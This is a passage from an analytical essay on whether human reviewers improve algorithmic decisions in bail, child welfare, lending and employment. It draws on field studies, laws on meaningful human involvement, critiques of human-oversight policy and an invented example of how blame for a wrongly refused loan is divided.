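"The tool alone" means something different in each study. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's threshold until it released as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%.

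The threshold for recommending cash bail matters a great deal when the predicted event is rare. Police arrested about 5% of the defendants for a new violent crime. Suppose about 5% would also have committed one after release on a signature bond. A tool that recommends cash bail for 36 people in 100 is then wrong about at least 31 of them, even if it identifies every future offender. A judge who requires cash bail from 25 people in 100 and misses all 5 future offenders is wrong about 30. The county's threshold therefore made the PSA almost certain to have a higher error rate than the judges, however well it ranked the defendants.

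In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and about 17% of defendants stayed in jail. The judges and the tool were therefore about equally strict, and the judges did worse because of whom they chose to detain.

Both results can therefore be right. Letting judges override the recommendations would spare many people unnecessary cash bail if a county would otherwise apply them automatically, with thresholds like Dane County's. If the county could choose its threshold freely, the mid-Atlantic result suggests that most judges would add mistakes by overriding the recommendations.

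Other differences may have contributed. The Dane County paper describes the same judge deciding with and without the PSA. If there was in fact only one judge, that judge may have been as good as the best tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges. The Dane County judge also decided at a hearing, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges generally made up their minds from the report before they saw the defendant.

### Harsher than the tool in Utah

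In Utah, the same instrument was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the PSA with 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges decided online from the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a random half of the arrests, they also received the PSA.

In 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA, judges imposed cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release. When judges saw the PSA, they imposed cash bail despite a recommendation to release in 46.1% of cases. The PSA recommended release in about 64% of the cases where judges saw it, so they rejected roughly seven in ten of those recommendations.

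It is hard to tell whether these overrides prevented harm. Within two years, police rearrested 14.8% of the people from whom judges required cash bail against the PSA's advice, compared with 11.8% of those whom both the judge and the PSA favoured releasing. The judges may have been picking out slightly riskier people. But about 85% of the people in these override cases were not rearrested, and nobody can tell whether bail was the reason.

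Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types: those who would not offend whatever the judge decided, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only if released without cash bail, and those who would offend only if the judge imposed it (perhaps because they lost a job while in jail). Cash bail prevents a crime only for the third type. An override that imposes it on anyone else burdens the defendant and protects no one. Each defendant receives only one decision, so no one can observe which type he is.

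In the Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies, whether a decision counts as correct depends only on how the defendant would behave if released. A strict decision about someone who would offend if released therefore counts as correct even if it would not stop him from offending.

For Utah, the researchers gave a range of answers by varying their assumptions about how bad cash bail is, how bad a crime is after each decision, and how much regret about an unnecessary decision should count. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the more combinations of these assumptions favoured showing judges the PSA. Given the same data, someone who thinks a few nights in jail are a minor matter may therefore prefer the judges' own decisions, while someone who worries about lost jobs and homes will tend to prefer decisions made with the PSA.

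Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal courts, mostly from 2010 to 2025. They conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find that comparisons of tools with judges give mixed results and that there is little evidence on when overrides help. Their search was not exhaustive, but the studies above are consistent with these conclusions.

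Their review also suggests that the judges in these studies had plenty of errors to correct. It cites a systematic review of pretrial tools that put a common measure of accuracy between 0.64 and 0.73. The measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to misbehave than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A tool at 0.7 ranks three in ten such pairs the wrong way round. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges failed to improve on predictions of about this quality, and a lack of errors to correct can't explain why.

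### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

The best evidence in favor of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that the child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen also labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

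For a time, a fault in the system made some of the scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros for values that were not zero, so families with a history could look as if they had none. The county later found and disclosed the fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the true score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. Workers could not have based this difference on the displayed score, because it fell in the same range for all these families. The investigators' findings support the workers' decisions. After the visits, the county provided services in more than half of the cases where the displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others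 in that range.

Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, workers were about as likely to investigate a family that should have had the mandatory label as one that did have it. The program missed families who needed a visit, and workers found many of them, which is close to what we would expect if the argument from acceptance were right.

#### Where the effect was smaller

The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They sent an investigator to 66% of all families with a mandatory label, and to 57% of those whose label was a mistake. The researchers found no such clear pattern for lower scores that overstated the risk.

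Workers rejected 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the wrong ones. Most of the rejected labels could have been wrong only if about 40% or more of all mandatory labels were wrong, which seems unlikely because most displayed scores were close to the correct ones. So even in the best case for reviewers, most overrides of this label probably did not correct a calculation error. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the score covered only one kind of risk and the county did not expect workers to follow it every time.

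De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed records after the event, so they could not test why the workers succeeded, but they suggest two main reasons. First, the workers heard the call and could open the family's records, which still had the correct values for the facts that the program had read as zero. Second, the workers had learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. A worker hired after that might not have checked the family's records.

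In the study, a score is wrong if it differs from what the same program would have calculated from the right data, and a person who reads the right data can notice the difference. The study doesn't show that workers could spot a score that was calculated correctly but underestimated the danger to a child. The inflated fee at Wells Fargo was also a data error, but employees there may never have seen it.

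### Overrides in lending

Most credit scores are higher for safer borrowers, so a bank accepts applicants above its threshold and refuses those below it. Lenders distinguish two kinds of override. In a low-side override, a loan officer approves someone whose score is too low, perhaps because she has since paid off the medical debt that lowered it. In a high-side override, the officer refuses someone whose score is high enough, perhaps because his employer has just closed.

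The selective labels problem affects only one of the two kinds of override. If a loan officer approves an applicant with a low score, the bank finds out within a few years whether she repaid, but if the officer refuses an applicant with a high score, the bank never learns whether he would have repaid. The bank can therefore total its losses from the approvals but has no figure for the needless refusals. This gives an officer who wants to avoid blame a reason to refuse, much as a judge has a reason to detain defendants when only his mistaken releases are visible.

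The bank's idea of a good override may also differ from the applicant's. Suppose a bank earns £500 on each repaid loan and loses £4,500 on each default. An officer makes 50 low-side overrides, and 44 of these borrowers repay. The bank earns £22,000 from them and loses £27,000 on the other six, so it is £5,000 worse off and will probably tell the officer to stop. But 44 people who would have been refused on their scores alone got loans they could afford. The six who defaulted may have been better off with a refusal.

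A bank could check its high-side overrides by approving a random sample of the applicants whom officers wanted to refuse and seeing how many repay. Its score predicts that these loans will make money, so the test would cost little unless the officers are right.

The lending professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues would have got more points back by following the AI than by choosing for themselves. This gives reason to doubt that loan officers' overrides usually improve results. However, the participants were choosing between strangers online, whereas a loan officer may have bank statements and a conversation to go on.

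### Small adjustments and large errors

Some reviewers can adjust a number, such as a salary offer or a predicted exam result, rather than only accept or reject it. This seems safer, because a reviewer who mostly trusts the output can still correct it a little. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova that tested this idea in autumn 2021.

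Researchers asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, using short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers matched these estimates so that they were almost identical, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average. When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident about their predictions.

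Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although for the model's estimates the decline was small enough that it could have been due to chance. More worryingly, the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. In the terms used earlier, c was lowest for the outputs with the largest errors.

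The students had only a short profile, which gives no sign that an estimate is badly off, whereas the Allegheny workers had the phone call and the full records. This extra information and the workers' training probably explain much of the difference between the two results. The experiment also suggests that an organisation can make people more willing to use a program by letting them change its output, whether or not the changes improve it.

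Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports a broader comparison from MIT, in which AI alone did better on average than people and AI together on decision-making tasks, while the combination did best on creative tasks such as producing text and images. A bank or court can't tell from this average whether its own reviewers would do better or worse than the program, since results varied even among 62 judges in one city.

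None of these field studies had people review advice from a language model. Ben-Michael and colleagues did test one in place of the Dane County judge, and it classified defendants less accurately than the judge had. Language models have improved so much since their October 2024 paper that the result may not hold for current ones. They also tested the model on its own, so the result doesn't show what a judge would do with its advice.

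Unlike the PSA and the Allegheny score, a language model can write out reasons for a recommendation. Those reasons might help a reviewer notice that the model has misread a file, or they might seem so complete that she never opens the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this risk about explanations in general, and think that if the Allegheny screen had displayed the facts behind each score, workers might have discovered the fault or might have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

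## What makes human review more than a signature

The call workers in Allegheny County had their own information about each family, knew the job, and could reject the score. An employee with none of these advantages can still click "approve", and the organisation can still say that a human made the decision. Lawyers and regulators use the phrase "meaningful human involvement" to distinguish the first kind of review from the second.

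Here, a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful if she has information about the case and the output, the competence to judge both, enough time, the authority to change the result, and no reason to fear a penalty for changing it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses a slightly different list. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and others, and treats time and training as things the employer should provide. One of the four is "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer wants to protect the people affected. The European professionals who put their company's interests before fairness might fail that condition. This section leaves it out because an outsider can check an employee's workload far more easily than her motives.

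The EDPS also defines meaningful involvement as involvement that improves the system's decisions. The five conditions are required for useful review but don't guarantee it, because they describe the reviewer's situation rather than the result. A reviewer can meet all five and still do harm. The mid-Atlantic bail judges had authority, experience and more information than the tool, and most of them did worse than it would have done.

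### From a wrong output to a correction

A reviewer corrects a wrong output only if she examines the file, recognises the mistake, and overrides the output. Time mostly affects whether she examines the file. Information and competence affect whether she recognises the mistake, and authority and the fear of a penalty affect whether she acts on it. The share of wrong outputs she reverses (c in the earlier formula) is the share she examines, times the share of those she recognises as wrong, times the share of those she then overrides.

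| Invented office | Now | Better training | More time | Training, time and no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files she examines | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Mistakes she recognises in those files | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Recognised mistakes she overrides | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs reversed | 10% | 16% | 22.5% | about 65% |

Training, the usual remedy, raises the correction rate in this office only from 10% to 16%, because the reviewer still leaves most files unread and lets half of the mistakes she recognises stand. Changes that lead her to correct more mistakes could also lead her to reverse more correct outputs, so the office would have to measure both effects.

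### A flag without a reason

Suppose a clerk receives a benefit claim marked "high risk" with no explanation. She checks the claimant's identity, address and income and finds nothing wrong. She still cannot be sure the rating is wrong, because the program may have based it on something she did not check.

In the welfare example near the beginning, the program flagged 65 claims, of which 16, or about 25%, were fraudulent. Assume that honest claims always pass the clerk's check. If she doesn't know what to look for and catches only four of the 16 frauds, 61 claims pass and 12 of them, about 20%, are fraudulent, so passing her check is weak evidence that a claim is honest. If the screen shows the reason for each flag and she catches 14 of the 16, only two of the 51 claims that pass are fraudulent, about 4%, and she can pay those claims with some confidence.

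The reasons a program gives can also mislead reviewers. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when a program gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites similar studies, including one in which people trusted explanations that had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

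A reason is probably useful only if the reviewer can check it. A clerk who is told "same bank account as two other claims" can look up the record to confirm or refute it, whereas "unusual payment pattern" sounds informative but doesn't tell her where to look.

### Skill at the job and skill with the score

A reviewer who is good at her job may still judge the program poorly. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

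In the Basque Country, judges receive scores from a tool that police first used to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores. Even a judge who has heard hundreds of such cases may not know whether "high risk" means that one in two men with this score goes on to attack his partner, or one in 20.

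Training helps, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. The EDPS recommends showing trainees real examples of the system's failures, because studies suggest that people who have seen an automated system fail are less inclined to trust it blindly.

People who stop making a decision unaided may also lose the ability to make it. Green lists this among the long-known effects of automation. Allegheny County's review could therefore get worse as the workers who learned the job without a score retire, even if nobody changes the software or the rules.

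### Ninety seconds a file

Suppose a reviewer has to clear 300 cases in a 7.5-hour working day. That leaves her 90 seconds for each, without a break. If reading a file properly takes six minutes, she could read 75 and would have no time for the other 225. Even if she never missed a mistake in those 75, she would catch only about a quarter of the wrong outputs, unless she could tell in advance which files needed attention.

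The office would need four reviewers to read all 300 files. That may be the real obstacle, because organisations usually buy these systems to make decisions faster. Paying four careful readers may use up most of the expected saving.

A quick review can be adequate, however, if the check is simple. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Ninety seconds is enough to compare a date of birth in two records, but not to work out whether six months of payslips explain a gap in someone's reported income. The number of seconds per case, which critics and journalists tend to quote, means little unless we also know what the reviewer had to check.

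### Permission to disagree

Advisers in Poland's public employment offices had formal authority to override an automated system, but that authority was hard to use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, the system sorted jobseekers into three categories, using data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much help a person received. The EDPS reports that advisers had too much work, too little training, and no clear guidelines on when to override. The way the system displayed its results also made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

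Having to justify an override doesn't remove a reviewer's authority the way a ban like that does. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory labels and still rejected about a third of them. Requiring a short written reason may even improve decisions, if it stops reviewers from overriding on a whim.

To be a safeguard, a reviewer must also have the authority to change how an algorithm is used, not just to comment on it or forward its results. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

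#### Who has to explain herself

A recommendation can shield a reviewer from blame, as it may have done for Kentucky's judges. One could check whether an organisation adds to the pressure to accept by comparing two employees who made equally bad decisions, one by overriding a recommendation and the other by accepting one. If only the first has to explain herself to a manager, the organisation is penalising overrides, even if its handbook encourages them.

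Even if reviewers aren't penalized simply for reversing outputs, their employer should be able to object when they do it carelessly, because careless reversals harm people too. The employer should treat careless acceptances the same way.

Targets can have the same effect as a threat. The EDPS attributes part of Robodebt's harm to employees who were formally responsible for validating debt notices but processed many without proper review because management wanted volume. This seems to conflict with the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme had removed the human element at the outset, though the two accounts may describe different stages or tasks.

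### What a low override rate can't prove

Outsiders can rarely watch reviewers at work, so they look at how often reviewers agree with the program. Police in Spain, for example, use a program called VioGén to estimate how likely domestic violence is, and an external audit found that they went along with what it recommended 95% of the time. Green notes that under European and British data protection guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the program too often.

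But a reviewer also agrees often when the program is usually right. In the invented example below, three offices each review 10,000 outputs.

| Invented office | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs reversed | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Right outputs reversed | 50 | 100 | 1,400 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 15% |
| Mistakes without review | 200 | 2,000 | 500 |
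| Mistakes after review | 100 | 2,000 | 1,800 |

North and East have the same override rate, but North's reviewers halve mistakes while East's don't reduce them. South's reviewers look the most independent but do the most damage. A rule requiring more overrides would put pressure on North, whose reviewers are doing well, but not on South.

The Polish advisers' workloads and their managers' prohibitions show that many of them were in no position to disagree with the program. The fact that they rarely overrode it would not be enough to show this, because they might simply have agreed with it.

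The EDPS proposes that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and apply safeguards accordingly. This is a sensible precaution, but heavy reliance does not prove that nobody was reading the files.

#### Planting mistakes

Airports test more directly whether security staff are paying attention. Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into the X-ray images that staff examine, and staff learn immediately whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends the idea as a way to keep reviewers alert.

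A benefits office could also measure how often its clerks reverse wrong outputs and how often they reverse right ones, which the override rate alone doesn't show. It could mix 100 invented claims with wrong outputs and 100 with right ones into the clerks' ordinary work. If the clerks reversed 70 of the wrong outputs and three of the right ones, the office would estimate the two rates at 70% and 3%. These estimates would hold only for the kinds of mistake it planted, and the clerks must not be able to recognise the invented claims.

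Another option is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the output. The organisation can then count how often they changed their minds and check whether they were right to. This distinguishes reviewers who agree with the program from those who defer to it, which a count of final decisions cannot do. It takes more work, because reviewers have to read every file as if there were no program.

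### What the law now asks of the reviewer

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a human's part in a decision can determine whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the employees' part had been much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. It also found that Ola had made some automated decisions about its drivers.

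Newer laws say more about what the human must do.

| Law | What it asks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement" | February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | 1 January 2027 |
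| California's SB 947 | An employer may not "rely solely" on a system to discipline or fire someone | 1 July 2027 |

#### Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs how companies design high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

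The EU AI Act covers information, competence and authority fairly well. It doesn't say how long a review should take or protect a reviewer from her manager, though a court might decide that ten seconds is too short for effective oversight. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

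The UK's act puts the word "meaningful" into the legal test, so an organisation can't escape the rules on automated decisions by having someone sign the result. The regulator and the courts will have to work out how much reading and thinking "meaningful" requires, because the act doesn't fully define it.

#### California's privacy rules

California's regulations come closest to a checklist for human review. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, meaning that a business uses its output without human involvement. Under the definition of human involvement quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses must comply from the start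 of 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

A draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) also covered cases in which a human reviewer uses a score as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. The agency narrowed the definition in 2025 after widespread criticism.

Suppose someone in OQ's position applies to a loan officer who understands the score, reads each application and has full authority, but still refuses 97 of every 100 people with low scores because she finds the score persuasive. The 2024 draft would have covered her decisions. Under the final rule, her review counts as human involvement, so these requirements probably don't apply to the business at all. But the EU's highest court could well treat the score as an automated decision, because the court considers how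 strongly lenders rely on it.

#### Firing by software

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system when it disciplines or fires someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

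National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that reads an employee's timecards and reports that he is chronically absent. A human opens his personnel file and sees that he is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the program's finding to fire him.

The reviewer in that example looked at something the program had not used. The law doesn't require this; it lets her corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output or with other evidence, such as witness interviews. A warehouse worker might have a low productivity score because his scanner keeps failing to record items. If his manager compares the score with the scanner's records, they will match, and the manager will have corroborated the output without learning anything about the worker.

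An earlier version of the bill would have made this harder. It included a duty to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, but the final text no longer has those words.

The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects that courts will have to settle its meaning. An employer has an obvious reason to claim that it relied on the program only a little. But once someone shows that it used such a system to discipline or fire an employee, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules on review and notice. That gives it a reason to keep records of what the reviewer looked at. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is unlikely to worry a large company by itself, though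 public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

SB 947 covers fewer decisions than its predecessor, which the governor vetoed in 2025, and it does not protect job applicants whom a program rejects. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill also applied to hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

### Green's objections

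Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they emphasise.

| What the policy emphasises | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | GDPR Article 22 |
| Preserving human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a human must make high-impact federal decisions |
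| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The counts reflect which documents he collected more than they reflect policy worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern US criminal risk tools or the Allegheny score, which he had deliberately searched for.

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect. Limits on solely automated decisions leave out most of the disputed government systems, where a human already makes the final decision, and they give agencies an incentive to add a token reviewer. Policies that rely on discretion assume that people override the right outputs, but most of the studies he reviews found that they don't. Policies that require meaningful input never define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand it and consider all relevant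 factors, but Green argues that each of these conditions either fails to improve decisions or is very hard to meet.

The mid-Atlantic bail study, which appeared after his article, supports him, but the Allegheny study doesn't, as he acknowledges. Some of his other evidence comes from experiments on laypeople, who lacked the call workers' training and access to records. Reviewers usually seem to fail under ordinary conditions, but it is less clear whether they would fail under good ones, because researchers have seldom tested that.

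#### Reassurance

Green also objects that these policies make people comfortable with algorithms they should reject. He discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in such tools, but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

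Green sees a contradiction here. There is no reason to show judges the scores if they never change a sentence, and they can improve sentencing only by changing some. The court therefore needed to ask whether the scores were good enough to do that, but judges' discretion allowed it to leave the question open.

More generally, he thinks that when officials trust an algorithm only if humans frequently correct it, they should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is persuasive when someone could fix the inaccuracy, but less so when the missing facts are too rare or too varied for any form to capture. A reviewer who can hear a claimant explain that her sister had been using her bank account, for example, has information that even a very good program would lack.

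The evidence for this objection also has a gap. Green shows that agencies point to human review when they defend their software. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as precise and objective, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics complained. But Green doesn't show that such agencies would have abandoned their programs if they couldn't have promised human review, and some might have run them with no reviewer at all.

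### "Humanwashing"

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026; not the Wilson who ran the hiring experiment) extends the complaint from policy to the language used to describe systems. Greenwashing is advertising that makes a product look better for the environment than it is. By analogy, humanwashing is describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it sound safe, without saying what the human does.

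They object to the word "loop" in particular. Engineers originally had in mind remote-controlled machines, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends back an instruction, and the next readings show its effect. A person supervising the machine can see a mistake and correct it. In lending or hiring, the system takes in an applicant's data and produces a decision, but it often receives no further information about the people turned down. The phrase therefore suggests a process of correction that many of these systems don't have.

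In the MIT comparison mentioned earlier, people working with AI did worse on decision tasks than the better of the two alone. The paper adds that the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and to do better than the people alone when the people were better. If this pattern holds, a reviewer becomes less useful as the software improves, which agrees with the break-even calculation.

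Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence for it. When the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human review likely to be humanwashing. That seems hasty, because many organisations have never measured their reviewers. The evidence may be missing only because nobody looked for it, and some of those reviewers may be as good as Allegheny's. The questions are still the right ones to ask a bank that says its loan officers make the final decision, and a bank that can't answer them shouldn't present those officers as a safeguard.

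### Whether better review would answer the critics

One reply to both critiques is that the failures of badly designed review don't show that well-designed review would fail. If advisers fail because they lack time and their managers forbid overrides, the employer could give them more time and allow overrides. The EDPS takes roughly this view. It considers most existing expectations of reviewers too optimistic, but recommends training, clearer screens, protection for people who override the system, and sometimes a second reviewer.

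The effect of a second reviewer depends heavily on the details. Suppose two reviewers independently check the outputs of the earlier program, 500 of which are wrong out of 10,000, and each reverses 30% of the wrong outputs and 4% of the right ones.

| Invented example | Wrong outputs reversed | Right outputs reversed | Mistakes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 500 |
| One reviewer | 150 | 380 | 730 |
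| Two reviewers, either can override | 255 | 745 | 990 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 45 | 15 | 470 |

A second reviewer adds to the damage if either reviewer can override alone. If both must agree to override, review does better than no review, but only slightly and with twice the reviewing work. It is also optimistic to assume that the reviewers' judgments are independent, because two people with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes, and a second reviewer who sees the first one's decision may just accept it. The EDPS therefore distinguishes between reviewing in sequence and reviewing in parallel, where neither person knows what the other decided.

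*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for designing review, based on discussions among researchers from several disciplines at a 2025 seminar. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

They also distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the human detects wrong outputs and overrides them. At the highest, human and machine together do better than either alone, which requires the reviewer to leave right outputs in place as well as correct wrong ones. An organisation that promises a human decision usually implies at least that its reviewers will detect errors, but it often provides only someone who can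 take over when the system fails.

Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it expects the algorithm to predict better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check the predictions. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Green accepts that some changes help, such as having people decide before they see the output, but thinks it is still unclear how much they can help.

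Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too write that nobody yet understands the conditions for effective oversight. The two sides therefore disagree less about the evidence than about what to do until there is more of it. Green would not let an agency rely on human review in the meantime. The framework treats review as one layer among several and is meant to improve it. For a program that stops people's benefits, Green's position looks stronger, because claimants are harmed if the reviewers turn out to be ineffective. Relying on review while trying to improve it is less risky when a program only puts files in order for a clerk who will read them all anyway.

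Even the EDPS thinks human reviewers can't fix some faults. It argues that lawmakers should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights, and that adding a human makes such systems look more acceptable than they are. Robodebt's income averaging would have been unlawful even if a well-trained employee had spent an hour on each file before approving the debt.

Gaube and colleagues also warn about oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power to do it. A clerk is in that position if her name goes on 300 decisions a day but she has only 90 seconds for each file and her manager forbids overrides.

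## Who answers for the harm

The fifth step of the argument from acceptance holds that whoever accepts an output is answerable for the harm. That would include a clerk who accepts a wrong refusal while handling 300 files a day with no permission to override, and she seems a poor person to blame. The step is more plausible on some readings of "answerable" than on others.

### Cause, blame, compensation and explanation

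Roughly, a person causes a harm if it would not have happened without something they did. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes the collision that follows, but she is not to blame if she had the car serviced and was driving carefully, because blame is a criticism of how someone behaved.

An employer usually has to pay compensation for damage that its employees do in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. A company can also owe someone an explanation without having made the final decision. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain its scoring to CK, although the phone company refused her the contract.

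A person can help cause a refusal without being to blame for it, though the two are easily confused. An applicant refused by a bank helped cause the refusal by applying, and the employee who signed it helped cause it too. We therefore can't conclude that the employee is at fault just because the bank says the employee made the final decision.

Blame usually requires two further conditions, which Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) call causal and epistemic in *Don't blame me*. The person's actions must have led to the harm, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. The causal condition is often called the control condition, and it seems fair to add that the person could have acted differently without an unreasonable sacrifice. The epistemic condition, or knowledge condition, has to include what a careful person would have found out, because otherwise a reviewer could escape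 blame by never opening a file.

### One refused loan

In this invented case, a vendor sells banks a credit score that counts any month without data as a missed payment. The vendor found in testing that this lowers the scores of people who have recently changed banks, and said so in an appendix to the manual. A bank bought the score, and nobody there read the appendix. A manager there expects loan officers to clear 90 files a day and calls in anyone who overrides the score more than twice a week.

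Nadia changed banks in March and has never missed a payment. She applies for a £6,000 loan. Tom, a loan officer, sees "high risk, refuse" on his screen, spends five minutes on her file, and confirms the refusal. She borrows from another lender and pays £900 more in interest.

| | What they could have changed | What they knew or should have known | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, the reviewer | This one refusal | Her statements were available, but nothing told him what to look for | A little |
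| The manager | The daily target and the penalty for overrides | Nobody can read a year of statements in five minutes | A lot |
| The bank's executives | Whether to use the score, and how to test it first | The contents of the manual | A lot |
| The vendor | The formula | The fault itself | The most |

Tom accepted the output, but he is the least to blame of the four. The others never saw Nadia's file, but each had more control over what happened to people like her, and the vendor knew about the fault.

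The ranking changes with the facts. If Tom had half an hour for each file and the screen warned him about recent bank changes, he would meet both conditions and deserve a good deal of blame. If the vendor had put its warning on the first page in plain words, the executives would have had less excuse for missing it, and the vendor would deserve less blame. So the fifth step is sometimes right about a reviewer, but acceptance alone doesn't make it right. It also depends on what the reviewer could see and what the consequences of refusing would have been.

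Finding one of the four parties more to blame also doesn't make the others less so. If Tom turns out to have been playing a game on his phone, he is more to blame than he seemed, but the vendor is just as much to blame as before. Compensation is different because the total is fixed. Nadia lost £900, and if the bank pays her all of it, the vendor owes her nothing more, though the bank may try to recover some of the money from the vendor. People who argue about responsibility often assume that blame works the same way, and that finding one party guilty lets the others off.

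### Matthias's responsibility gap

The vendor in Nadia's case knew about the fault, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in his 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap* that with machines that learn, there may be nobody who knew about a fault.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine has this control, and is at fault if they fail to use it.
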